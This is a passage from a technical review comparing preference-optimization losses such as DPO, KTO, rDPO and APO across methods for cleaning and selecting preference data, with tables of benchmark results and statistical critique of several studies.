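Llama3-8B first learned to imitate the chosen responses, then trained on the pairs with a preference loss, making one pass through the data in each stage. The average reward is the mean score that a reward model from outside the committee of six gave to Llama3-8B's responses to test prompts. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the response from the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the one from the model trained on raw data.

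With DPO, only 22 of the 52 cleaned datasets gave a higher average reward than the raw data. VoteMaj-R was the only method that raised the average reward on all four original datasets.

### What majority voting did for each loss

Yeh and Li then trained with eight losses on the raw data, the VoteMaj-R data and the Tag-Cmp data, producing 96 models. The losses were DPO, rDPO, IPO, KTO, SLiC and three that are new to this report. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) need no reference model, and both add a term that rewards imitating the chosen response. Alignment via optimal transport (AOT) sorts the scores within a batch and compares the sorted lists instead of treating each pair separately.

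This table gives the change in average reward from VoteMaj-R:

| Loss | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 | +0.98 |
| rDPO | +1.15 | +0.13 | +1.14 | +0.34 | +0.69 |
| IPO | +0.93 | +0.29 | +2.40 | +0.18 | +0.95 |
| KTO | +0.36 | +0.03 | −0.46 | +0.07 | 0.00 |

KTO gained less from cleaning than DPO did on every dataset. KTO's gain minus DPO's was −0.93 on Anthropic-HH, −0.11 on UltraFeedback, −2.62 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.26 on HelpSteer2. The same differences for IPO were small, some positive and some negative. Nearly all of rDPO's shortfall relative to DPO came from PKU-SafeRLHF.

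KTO and cleaning are substitutes by the definition used so far, but there is no sign that either does part of the other's job, as the term usually implies. On the raw data, KTO scored below DPO on all four datasets, by between 0.32 and 2.49 points. A developer who used KTO instead of cleaning would have kept the same raw labels and ended up with a worse model than DPO produced from them.

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected DPO to do better on clean data and KTO to do better on noisy data. These results fit only the first half of their advice. Cleaning widened DPO's lead over KTO in every case, but KTO was never ahead before cleaning, even on Anthropic-HH, where perhaps a quarter of the labels are wrong.

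### How much of this could be chance

Yeh and Li don't report how many times they trained each model, and their scores have no error bars. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary. They removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF with the filter that compares the two responses' difficulty, and DPO scored 7.11, 6.32, 6.93 and 6.72. The dip at 20% has no obvious cause. If these differences are due to chance, a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the standard error is about 0.4 for a gain and 0.6 for an interaction.

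By that estimate, KTO's drop in the opening example is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance, while the interaction of −2.62 is more than four standard errors. So there is fairly strong evidence that cleaning helped DPO much more than KTO on this dataset, but only weak evidence that it harmed KTO.

The DPO result also held when Yeh and Li repeated the runs with Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, phi-2 and Llama3.2-1B. The next table compares the average change from VoteMaj-R in those four models with the change in Llama3-8B.

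| | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Mean of the other four | +1.15 | +0.01 | +2.10 | −0.15 |

This check matters because they picked VoteMaj-R and Tag-Cmp for the crossed experiment based on how well the two methods did with DPO and Llama3-8B. Lucky DPO runs would have helped a method get picked, and the other losses would then seem to gain less than DPO. Luck of this kind may well explain the small gains on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, but it clearly doesn't explain the gains on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF.

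KTO has no such repeats, and PKU-SafeRLHF has at least one result that is hard to explain. VoteMaj flags every pair that VoteAll flags, plus others. Removing VoteAll's smaller set cut DPO's reward from 6.32 to 3.27, yet removing VoteMaj's larger set raised it to 8.48. The prompts in this dataset ask for harmful things. Perhaps a model trained on it tends either to refuse most of them or to comply with most of them, and a modest change in the data can switch it from one to the other. Scores would then cluster around high and low values, and 0.3 would underestimate the variation. Both of KTO's scores are near the low value, so cleaning may have failed to change which way the model tends.

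The largest reversal in the benchmark looks even less reliable. On HelpSteer2, CPO's reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305 after VoteMaj-R, while DPO's rose from 6.509 to 6.834 and those of the other six losses also rose. But GPT-4o rated the CPO model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on raw data on 70.5% of prompts, one of the better results on that dataset. A failed run or a misprint seems more likely than a real 2.6-point drop that GPT-4o's ratings didn't reflect. Without that result, CPO's mean gain is 0.70, about the same as rDPO's.

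### Does each loss have its own best filter?

Yeh and Li suggest that AOT and ORPO work best with VoteMaj-R because these losses are sensitive to noisy labels, which voting removes. They suggest that KTO and rDPO gain more from the informative prompts that Tag-Cmp selects because these losses already tolerate noise. The last two columns show the number of datasets, out of four, on which VoteMaj-R did better than Tag-Cmp.

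| Loss | Mean change, VoteMaj-R | Mean change, Tag-Cmp | VoteMaj-R ahead by reward | VoteMaj-R ahead by win-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.98 | +0.33 | 4 | 2 |
| AOT | +0.84 | +0.21 | 3 | 4 |
| ORPO | +0.82 | +0.05 | 4 | 2 |
| SLiC | +0.73 | +0.44 | 3 | 2 |
| IPO | +0.95 | +0.86 | 2 | 1 |
| rDPO | +0.69 | +0.60 | 2 | 1 |
| KTO | 0.00 | +0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | −0.13 | +0.63 | 1 | 3 |

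The case for AOT is reasonable, since both measures favour VoteMaj-R. ORPO's mean depends on one result, a rise of 2.47 on UltraFeedback, where no other loss gained more than 0.34. ORPO gained an average of 0.27 on the other three datasets.

The evidence that Tag-Cmp works better than VoteMaj-R is weaker for the noise-tolerant losses. With rDPO, each filter wins on two of the four datasets by reward, and the mean gain is slightly larger with VoteMaj-R. Tag-Cmp is ahead only on win-tie rate. With KTO, Tag-Cmp is ahead on both measures, but the average difference in reward is 0.02. If the two filters were equally good and each dataset were a coin toss, one or the other would win at least three of the four datasets 62% of the time.

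Noise tolerance also doesn't predict well which losses gain from cleaning. IPO, usually considered a robust loss, gained as much from voting as DPO did. The table supports using VoteMaj-R as a default for most losses, but KTO gained little from either filter.

Fujisawa and colleagues report a compatible result on Anthropic-HH, where removing the labels their method identified as wrong improved alignment across the training methods they tried. VoteMaj-R also raised the reward on that dataset for all eight losses, including KTO.

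### Robust DPO did worse than DPO

In the experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues, rDPO beat DPO on Anthropic-HH. It lost to DPO on every dataset here.

| | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, raw data | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| rDPO, raw data | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| rDPO, after VoteMaj-R | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

Even after cleaning, rDPO scored below DPO on the raw labels. On raw Anthropic-HH it had the lowest reward of all eight losses.

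An obvious possible explanation for rDPO's low scores is the assumed flip rate ε, but the paper doesn't give its value. Whichever software the benchmark used, ε probably wasn't 0, the default for rDPO in the documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used training tool. At 0, the loss is identical to DPO. Counting the two cleaned versions of each dataset, rDPO scored below DPO in all 12 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the two losses were the same.

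If ε was fixed at some positive value, it was probably wrong for most of the datasets, since their flip rates must differ, and more wrong after cleaning. An outdated ε makes rDPO push margins too far, so it could explain part of the smaller gain from VoteMaj-R. It's harder to see why a fixed ε would lower rDPO's result by 1.8 points on raw Anthropic-HH, where the true flip rate is probably high. The value that Chowdhury and colleagues found best, 0.1, adds just 0.125 to the weight of each pair. Real errors that follow a pattern would hurt rDPO more than DPO, as content-dependent flips did in the tests, but a learning rate that didn't suit rDPO would also do this. The benchmark can't separate these explanations.

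### Removing pairs or swapping labels

Five of the detection methods allow a direct comparison between removing pairs and swapping labels, on four datasets each. Removing pairs gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 cases. Swapping labels was usually worse than leaving the data alone. It beat the raw data in only 3 cases, compared with 13 for removing pairs.

The gap between removing flagged pairs and swapping their labels was widest for VoteMaj on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing gave 8.48 and swapping gave 3.18. It was narrowest for VoteAll, which flags a pair only when the whole committee agrees, and there each option did better on two datasets. This is consistent with the worked example on effective sample size, since a unanimous vote should raise fewer false alarms than a majority vote.

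Yeh and colleagues examined the Anthropic-HH pairs in which their judges had called both responses bad. They traced 39% of these pairs to harmful suggestions, 36% to false or irrelevant content, and none to a simple labelling mistake.

Swapping the labels can even make such pairs worse, because the model learns in the first stage of training to imitate whichever response is labeled "chosen". After a swap, it imitates the response that annotators had rejected. If every run started from the same model, the advantage of removal might therefore be smaller.

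Yeh and Li also ask why the committee did better than GPT-4o alone. They read 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH on which the two disagreed and found that the responses were usually close in quality. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee splits its vote and tends to remove the pair. But a split vote keeps the pair, and if six models voted at random, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge who picked at random. The committee could still have removed more of them than GPT-4o did, for a different reason. GPT-4o gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so it may often have scored two bad responses equally, and a tie also keeps the pair.

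### How much to remove

For two of the filters, Yeh and Li chose what share of the data to remove. They tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and concluded that the best share is between 20% and 30%, close to the error rate that others have estimated for Anthropic-HH.

The win-tie rate gives some support for this, since it was highest with 20% or 30% of the data removed in five of eight cases. The average reward gives less support, peaking at 10% in four cases, at 30% in two, and at 20% and 40% in one each. On UltraFeedback, the model did worse with the reward-gap filter than with no cleaning at every share removed, and the drop grew with each step, from 0.12 at 10% to 0.38 at 40%. UltraFeedback's labels appear to be cleaner than most, so a filter finds fewer errors there and discards more good pairs.

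These two filters had an advantage over the rest, because the main comparison used the removal share that worked best for each dataset. VoteMaj-R had no such tuning and still outperformed them. The paper doesn't report what share VoteMaj-R removed, so a developer can't tell how far the flip rate might have fallen or what ε would have been right afterwards.

Tag-Cmp keeps only 6,000 prompts. If each prompt has one pair, this removes far more than 40% of every dataset except HelpSteer2, leaving 4% of Anthropic-HH, 8% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 11% of UltraFeedback and 69% of HelpSteer2. With one pass through the data and batches of 64 pairs, preference training on Anthropic-HH drops from about 2,500 steps to 94. DPO's reward still rose from 6.00 to 6.72.

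This may have little to do with complex prompts. In Im and Li's theory, random flips do little harm early in training, so stopping after 94 steps could itself be a defence against noise. The benchmark has no run on 6,000 randomly chosen pairs, which would have settled the question. KTO's reward on the same small dataset fell by 0.64. At the start of training, KTO gives each example half the weight that DPO gives a pair, so 94 steps may have been too few for it.

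### Two measures that disagree

Cleaning looks much better by win-tie rate than by average reward. Across the eight losses, two filters and four datasets, the reward fell in 9 of 64 cases, but the win-tie rate was above 50% in all 64. It was 63.5% for KTO with VoteMaj-R on PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the cases where the reward fell.

Part of the reason is that ties count as successes. Two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 65% against the other, so 50% is not the break-even point, although Yeh and Li treat it as one. They don't report how many of GPT-4o's judgments were ties. The PKU-SafeRLHF model trained on VoteMaj's swapped labels lost half its average reward and still had a win-tie rate of 55%, which suggests that the rates run high.

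With 200 prompts, a rate of 65% also has a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points, so most of the differences between filters are within sampling error. A comparison with human judges used only 50 prompts from Anthropic-HH. Yeh and Li describe the agreement as high but give no figure.

Average reward uses more data but has its own bias. The grader is a reward model, and VoteMaj-R selects pairs on which a committee of reward models agrees with the label. If the grader scores responses much as the committee does, it will favour models trained on that selection. The DPO results for Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF hint at this bias. VoteMaj-R led Tag-Cmp by 0.6 and 1.4 points of reward respectively, while GPT-4o put Tag-Cmp slightly ahead on both datasets. Two more reward models also put VoteMaj-R ahead on most datasets, but one of them comes from the same family as a committee member,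 and by its scores no cleaned version of UltraFeedback beat the raw one.

If the committee and the grader share preferences, VoteMaj-R would score higher under every loss, so the overlap can't by itself explain why DPO gained and KTO didn't. It could exaggerate the gap, because a loss that moves the model further toward the committee's preferences would also raise the grader's scores more.

### One setting for every loss

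Yeh and Li used the same training settings throughout, with β at 0.1, a learning rate of 0.00005 and one pass through the data. The effect of β depends on the loss, so using the same value doesn't ensure a fair comparison. IPO's loss is lowest when the difference in log-ratios is 1/(2β), which is 5 here. Hugging Face notes that β in SLiC is the reciprocal of the margin at which the loss goes flat, here a difference of 10, while DPO has no fixed stopping point.

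The fixed settings probably hurt KTO the most, because they ruled out lowering β and training for more passes, the usual remedies for its underfitting. A model that has barely moved from its starting point won't gain much from better labels, so underfitting would produce both KTO's low scores on raw data and its lack of gain from cleaning, even if KTO had no tolerance for noise. Ruling this out would require tuning each loss separately on the raw data and on the cleaned data.

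Cleaning also changes the responses that the model imitates before preference training, so it changes the model that preference training starts from and uses as a reference. Some of DPO's gain may come from this change. But for a given dataset, DPO and KTO started from the same model, and a better start should have helped both. Either it didn't help much, or KTO's training undid the benefit. Scores taken after the imitation stage would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report any. ORPO skips this stage because its loss includes an imitation term.

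### A crossed design from 2026

Nobody seems to have replicated the benchmark. The closest later experiment is in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, where Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained with four losses on one curated dataset and ran each setting four times.

They curated the data by rating each response individually. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts, and three copies of Qwen3-8B scored them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could lower the scores by up to 0.15. An answer counted as desirable if all three scores were at least 7 and undesirable if none was above 4. In both cases, the scores also had to be close enough to each other. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 answers qualified.

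KTO trained on all of these. The other losses need two answers to the same prompt, one of each kind, and there were 742 such pairs. For comparison, Yao and colleagues trained the same model on 10,000 ordinary pairs from UltraFeedback, which gave KTO 20,000 examples. The middle columns show scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, and the last column shows the change in length-corrected win rate against an older OpenAI model.

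| Loss | UltraFeedback | Curated data | Change | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.08 | 7.35 | +0.27 | +0.8 |
| KTO | 7.25 | 7.50 | +0.25 | +3.7 |
| SimPO | 7.23 | 7.38 | +0.15 | +2.3 |
| ORPO | 7.42 | 7.32 | −0.10 | −0.7 |

One dataset again helped some losses but not another, and this time repeated runs support the result. The MT-Bench scores have standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.09, so the interaction between ORPO and DPO (−0.37) is about six standard errors from zero. That calculation covers only variation between training runs, not variation from the choice of questions, and MT-Bench has just 80 questions.

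The losses ranked differently here, however. ORPO had improved with VoteMaj-R on every dataset but got worse here, while KTO improved as much as DPO on one measure and more on the other. The comparison does not isolate the effect of cleaning, because the curated answers came from the model being trained and the UltraFeedback answers came from other models. KTO also had more training examples than the pairwise losses.

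Only KTO has a better control, a set of 1,871 answers drawn at random from the same pool. KTO scored 7.10 when trained on these and 7.05 when trained on all 54,236 answers, so the strict selection added about 0.4 points and the size of the dataset hardly mattered. The results were less impressive with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 7.85 before any of this training, 7.80 after KTO on the curated answers, and 7.68 after KTO on UltraFeedback.

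So KTO can gain from curation, at least with Mistral. This may differ from the PrefCleanBench result because the two filters check different things. VoteMaj-R checks whether the chosen response is better than the rejected one, which is the information DPO uses. KTO uses a separate label for each response, and a pair of bad responses in the right order still passes the vote. The filter of Yao and colleagues checks each answer against a fixed standard, which is closer to the kind of label KTO uses. Testing this idea would require training with each combination of filter and loss on the same pool of responses, with the same number of examples each time.

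## Experiments on which pairs are kept and how they are built

A dataset can suit one loss and not another even when every label is correct. A chosen response may be better than the rejected one but worse than what the model already writes, and only some losses make such a response more likely. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by training one model on four datasets with five losses.

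### Four datasets from the same prompts

Every dataset used the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and every run started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The datasets differed in where the responses came from:

- CLAIR, short for "contrastive learning from AI revisions": the rejected response is the model's own answer, and the chosen one is GPT-4-turbo's lightly edited version of it.
- On-policy judge: the model wrote both responses, and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one.
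- Off-policy judge: other models wrote both responses, and the labels come from UltraFeedback. About 80% of the chosen responses came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena.
- Stronger Preferred: the rejected response is the model's own answer, and the chosen one is an answer that a stronger model wrote from scratch.

In one CLAIR pair, the model had miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table. The revision corrected the count from two to three and kept the outline of the answer. The two responses in a CLAIR pair shared on average 43% of their combined tokens, compared with 39% for the on-policy pairs, 24% for Stronger Preferred and 18% for the off-policy pairs.

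### Losses that fix the direction of change

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, which can grow in several ways. The chosen response can gain probability while the rejected one loses it, both can gain with the chosen one gaining more, or both can lose with the rejected one losing more. Anchored preference optimization (APO) is a family of losses that settle which of these happens. Write r_c and r_r for β times the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response, so that z = r_c − r_r. The two main versions are

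APO-zero: L = −σ(r_c) + σ(r_r)

APO-down: L = σ(r_c) − σ(r_c − r_r)

APO-zero raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The APO-down loss has two terms, one that lowers the chosen response's probability and one that widens its margin over the rejected response. At the start of training, the two terms' effects on the chosen response cancel, so only the rejected response loses probability. As the margin grows, the second term flattens out and the chosen response starts to lose probability too. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

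APO-zero is KTO for pairs with the reference point fixed at zero. Its losses for the original and swapped labels sum to zero for any scores, so it meets Nishimori and colleagues' symmetry condition and should tolerate random flips. For APO-down the same sum is σ(r_c) + σ(r_r) − 1, which isn't constant. Random flips therefore weaken the contrast between the two responses but don't weaken the downward push on their scores, so noisy labels should make APO-down lower the scores of all the responses it trains on.

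D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared both versions using DPO, a paired form of KTO whose reference point moves during training, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Each run made 18 passes through the data. MixEval-Hard is a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows each run's best MixEval-Hard score after any pass, as a change from the starting score of 41.45%.

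| Dataset | DPO | Paired KTO | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 | −1.00 | −1.95 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 | +2.45 | +0.65 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 | −1.20 | +2.45 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The SFT column probably contains misprints. Its results for the on-policy and CLAIR datasets are identical, and its best off-policy score is lower than the average over all 18 passes.

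Replacing the off-policy pairs with CLAIR pairs raised APO-zero's score by 6.85 points and lowered APO-down's by 3.75, an interaction of 10.6 points. The effect of each loss depends on how the chosen response compares with the model's own answers. Suppose the model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and a pair contains an 8 and a 6. The label is right, but APO-zero makes the 8 more likely, which makes the model worse. APO-down makes both responses less likely, which leaves more probability for the 9s. In a CLAIR pair, the chosen response improves on the model's own answer, so APO-zero helps by making it more likely and APO-down does harm by making it less likely. The model trained on CLAIR with APO-down wrote answers about 2,600 characters longer than before, perhaps because training had made both its usual answers and the good edits of them less likely.

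The +7.65 overstates the typical gain, because it is the best of 18 scores and so partly reflects luck. Averaged over all passes, the change on CLAIR was +2.93 for APO-zero and −5.22 for APO-down. APO-zero also did better on CLAIR on a later version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, where its best change was +5.95, against −1.20 for APO-down. On that version, APO-down's advantage on the off-policy pairs nearly disappeared, with best changes of +4.65 for APO-zero, +4.80 for APO-down and +4.05 for paired KTO, although APO-down still led by 2.3 points in the average over all passes. On AlpacaEval 2, with scores corrected for length, APO-down led by 4.8 points on the off-policy pairs and trailed by 11.4 on CLAIR. The evidence is therefore strong that APO-down is a poor choice for CLAIR, and moderate that it suits the off-policy pairs.

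These results suggest another reason KTO gained so little from majority voting in Yeh and Li's benchmark. The chosen responses that passed the vote may still have been worse than the model's own. Even a fixed standard like the one in Yao and colleagues' filter may not be enough for a strong model, because an answer that is a good example for a weak model can be a bad one for a stronger model.

Good chosen responses are not enough either. In Stronger Preferred, they all came from a stronger model, yet DPO lost 5 points and imitation did better than every loss that compares the two responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the responses. Training can reduce a comparison loss through any such difference, and two answers written independently differ in many ways, such as tone and layout. The probabilities of held-out responses moved similarly during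 training on CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, so a developer tracking those probabilities would not have noticed the problem.

DPO was not the best loss on any of the four datasets. Early in training it raised the rewards of both responses, as APO-zero did, and later it lowered them, as APO-down did. The best time to stop DPO may therefore depend on whether the chosen responses are better than the model's own.

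### Learning from two weak responses

Weak chosen responses should be less of a problem for DPO than for losses that always raise their probability, since DPO needs only a difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs, each once with DPO and once by imitating the chosen responses. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

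| Model | Before training | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The gains from DPO were small, but imitating the same chosen responses lowered the larger model's score by 7.8 points. Geng and colleagues conclude that the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, can improve a model even when both responses are worse than the model's own.

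In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer before further training. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed gave 1.1 headings per answer, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both responses gave 6.1.

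The same mechanism would magnify a systematic error. One extra heading has nothing to do with quality, but the difference was consistent, so it pushed the model far beyond anything in the data. Even a slight bias towards longer answers could have a similar effect if it were present throughout the dataset.

Training has a weaker effect when the chosen response is less consistently better than the rejected one. For 50,000 prompts, Geng and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter model's own answer as the chosen response and the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as the rejected one, without checking which was better. Some of these labels must be wrong, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. DPO on these pairs still raised the larger model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with every label reversed lowered it to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers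 lowered it to 62.7.

The paper also proves a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. A student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels over those of a worse teacher. Both teachers may be misleading on their own, but much of their error cancels in the comparison, so the difference between them can point in the right direction. With high probability, this training improves a student that is already strong.

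These experiments compare DPO with imitation. Like imitation, KTO and APO-zero raise the probability of the chosen response, so the off-policy results from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that both methods would gain less from such pairs than DPO does.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

A correctly labelled pair may also be too difficult for the model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that such pairs do active harm, and they propose Selective DPO, which removes them. The method has three steps:

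1. Split the dataset into random halves, train a model with DPO on each half, and use each model to compute the DPO loss of the pairs in the other half. Do this three times with new splits.
2. Average the three losses for each pair. A high average marks the pair as difficult.
3. Train the final model with DPO on the easier half of the pairs, in order from easy to difficult.

Difficulty in this sense is quite stable. Each of four models was trained ten times on different data, and a test pair counted as learned once its margin rose above 0.4 for good. The models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs, and ranking the pairs by average loss gave nearly the same order, with correlations of about 0.93. Sorting the pairs mattered much less than leaving out the difficult ones.

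The next table gives win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. Label smoothing is cDPO with ε = 0.4, and label flipping swaps the labels that a reward model flagged as wrong.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| DPO with label flipping | 13.1 | 15.9 |
| IPO | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| KTO | 9.1 | 12.4 |
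| SimPO | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| Selective DPO | 28.9 | 25.3 |

Gao, Li and colleagues took many of the comparison scores from the paper that introduced SimPO, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. Their own comparison, which used a shared training recipe, is more reliable. Adding the difficult half of UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 points across four models. Most of the gain remains after correcting for length, with Mistral rising from 15.1 to 27.1, but the same model rose only from 7.3 to 7.4 on MT-Bench.

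Selection lowered Mistral's performance in mathematics. Its score on GSM8K was 40.7 before preference training, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. The difficult pairs that the filter removed often included mathematical questions, and the model also tended to give correct answers in a conversational style that the test's scoring rejects. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6.

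The evidence that these pairs are difficult rather than mislabelled is not conclusive. A high loss means that the preference of a model trained on other pairs differs from the label, and a wrong label would also produce a high loss. To tell difficult pairs from mislabelled ones, Gao, Li and colleagues swapped the labels of the hardest 40% of a small, carefully built dataset, and performance still fell when training reached those pairs. But swapping helps only if more than half of the labels are wrong. If 45% of them were reversed, swapping would leave 55% reversed. Swapping also doesn't help with near-ties or pairs of bad responses. The test therefore rules out that most of the hard pairs are reversed, but many still could be. The harm from hard pairs was also greater on UltraFeedback, which Gao, Li and colleagues describe as containing mislabelled examples, than on the cleaner dataset.

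Varying the model's size gives better evidence. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. This could happen because larger models can learn from pairs that are too difficult for smaller ones. It could also happen because larger models tolerate more wrong labels, since Im and Li found that a smaller model tolerated fewer random flips. Either way, a developer can't clean a dataset once for models of every size. A ranking from the 3-billion-parameter model still helped a 7-billion-parameter one, though somewhat less than the larger model's own ranking.

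Selective DPO removes the pairs that DPO would weight most heavily. KTO and Dr. DPO already give less weight to such pairs within the loss, so they should gain less from this filter than DPO does. Gao, Li and colleagues tested the filter only with DPO.

### Keeping the pairs with the smallest gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They compute each pair's margin with a separate model already trained on preferences, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that a pair is most informative when the model is undecided, and that among pairs with margins of zero or more, DPO gives the most weight to those at zero.

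The argument doesn't cover negative margins, but the method ranks pairs by signed margin, so the pairs whose labels the scoring model contradicts most strongly come first. These pairs also have the highest loss, because the DPO loss falls as the margin rises. If both methods used the same scoring model, Selective DPO would first discard the pairs that Qi and colleagues most want to keep.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-SFT, with DPO on four datasets. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

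| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest margins, 10% | Selective DPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 | 16.58 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 | 17.46 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 | 16.69 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 | 18.09 |

The smallest-margin pairs beat a random tenth on every dataset, by an average of 1.1 points. That is roughly the sampling error of one score on a test with 805 prompts, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than the size of the gain. The comparison with Selective DPO is unfair. The original Selective DPO experiments kept 50% of the pairs and showed that keeping far fewer, which leaves only the easiest examples, gives poor results. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as selecting for large margins and low uncertainty in a reward model, which doesn't match the published version.

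Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the method as they state it. They trained a reward model on the selected tenth of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, where perhaps a quarter of the labels are reversed. If the scoring model could detect reversed labels, the selected tenth, which has the lowest margins, would consist mostly of them, and the reward model should have learned to rank responses backwards. Instead it scored 70.5% on a standard test, compared with 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for the full data. The scoring model's margin must therefore be a weak detector of wrong labels on this dataset, and the same rule could seriously harm the reward model if the detector were better.

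### Larger or smaller margins

The explicit margin is the difference between the scores that a reward model gives the two responses, while the implicit margin comes from the language model's own probabilities. Earlier studies found that training improves with large explicit margins and with small implicit ones, but these two rules often conflict on the same pair.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine them. At the best model for DPO's goal, the two margins are equal, so the distance between them shows how much the model has left to learn from a pair. Their score, the alignment potential, is

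|explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

The score is high when the reward model clearly separates the two answers and the language model doesn't yet. Using the absolute values of the margins protects against wrong labels. In one example, the reward model scored the wrong answer higher by 6.2, and the language model favored the right one by 5.5. With signed margins the score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average signed score. With absolute values it is 6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7, below the average absolute-value score of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often on pairs that the absolute version selected. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margins, so their method lacks this protection.

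With SimPO, keeping the 40% of pairs with the highest potential beat keeping a random 40% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, by 4.7 points for Llama-3-8B and 7.1 for Gemma-2-9B. Selecting by potential also worked best with DPO on Gemma. An accompanying theorem shows that always training on the pair with the largest discrepancy reaches a given error in less than half as many steps as random sampling. The theorem assumes that labels follow the true preference probabilities, so it doesn't cover wrong labels.

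In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues combined different curation methods with different losses. They trained each model on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then added 10,000 more from one of three sources: ordinary UltraFeedback prompts, prompts rewritten by the model and selected for the largest explicit margin, or prompts rewritten by the model and selected by alignment potential. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard.

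| Added data | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 24.2 | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| Ordinary prompts | 35.0 | 28.5 | 56.4 | 53.5 |
| Rewritten, largest explicit margin | 31.4 | 32.6 | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| Rewritten, highest potential | 35.4 | 34.6 | 56.6 | 60.9 |

Selecting data by explicit margin instead of adding ordinary prompts lowered Llama's score by 3.6 points with DPO and raised it by 4.1 with SimPO, an interaction of 7.7 points. For Gemma, the interaction was 7.9. The interaction kept its direction but shrank to 4.2 and 2.6 when the prompts were selected first and rewritten afterwards, and it was absent for Gemma on AlpacaEval 2. Selecting by alignment potential avoided the drop in score with DPO, but it still helped SimPO far more than DPO.

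The constant γ in SimPO's loss may be responsible. The loss subtracts γ from the margin before applying the logistic function, so it pushes the chosen response ahead by some distance even when the two responses are nearly equal. This is reasonable for pairs that differ clearly but harmful for near-ties, which selection by explicit margin removes.

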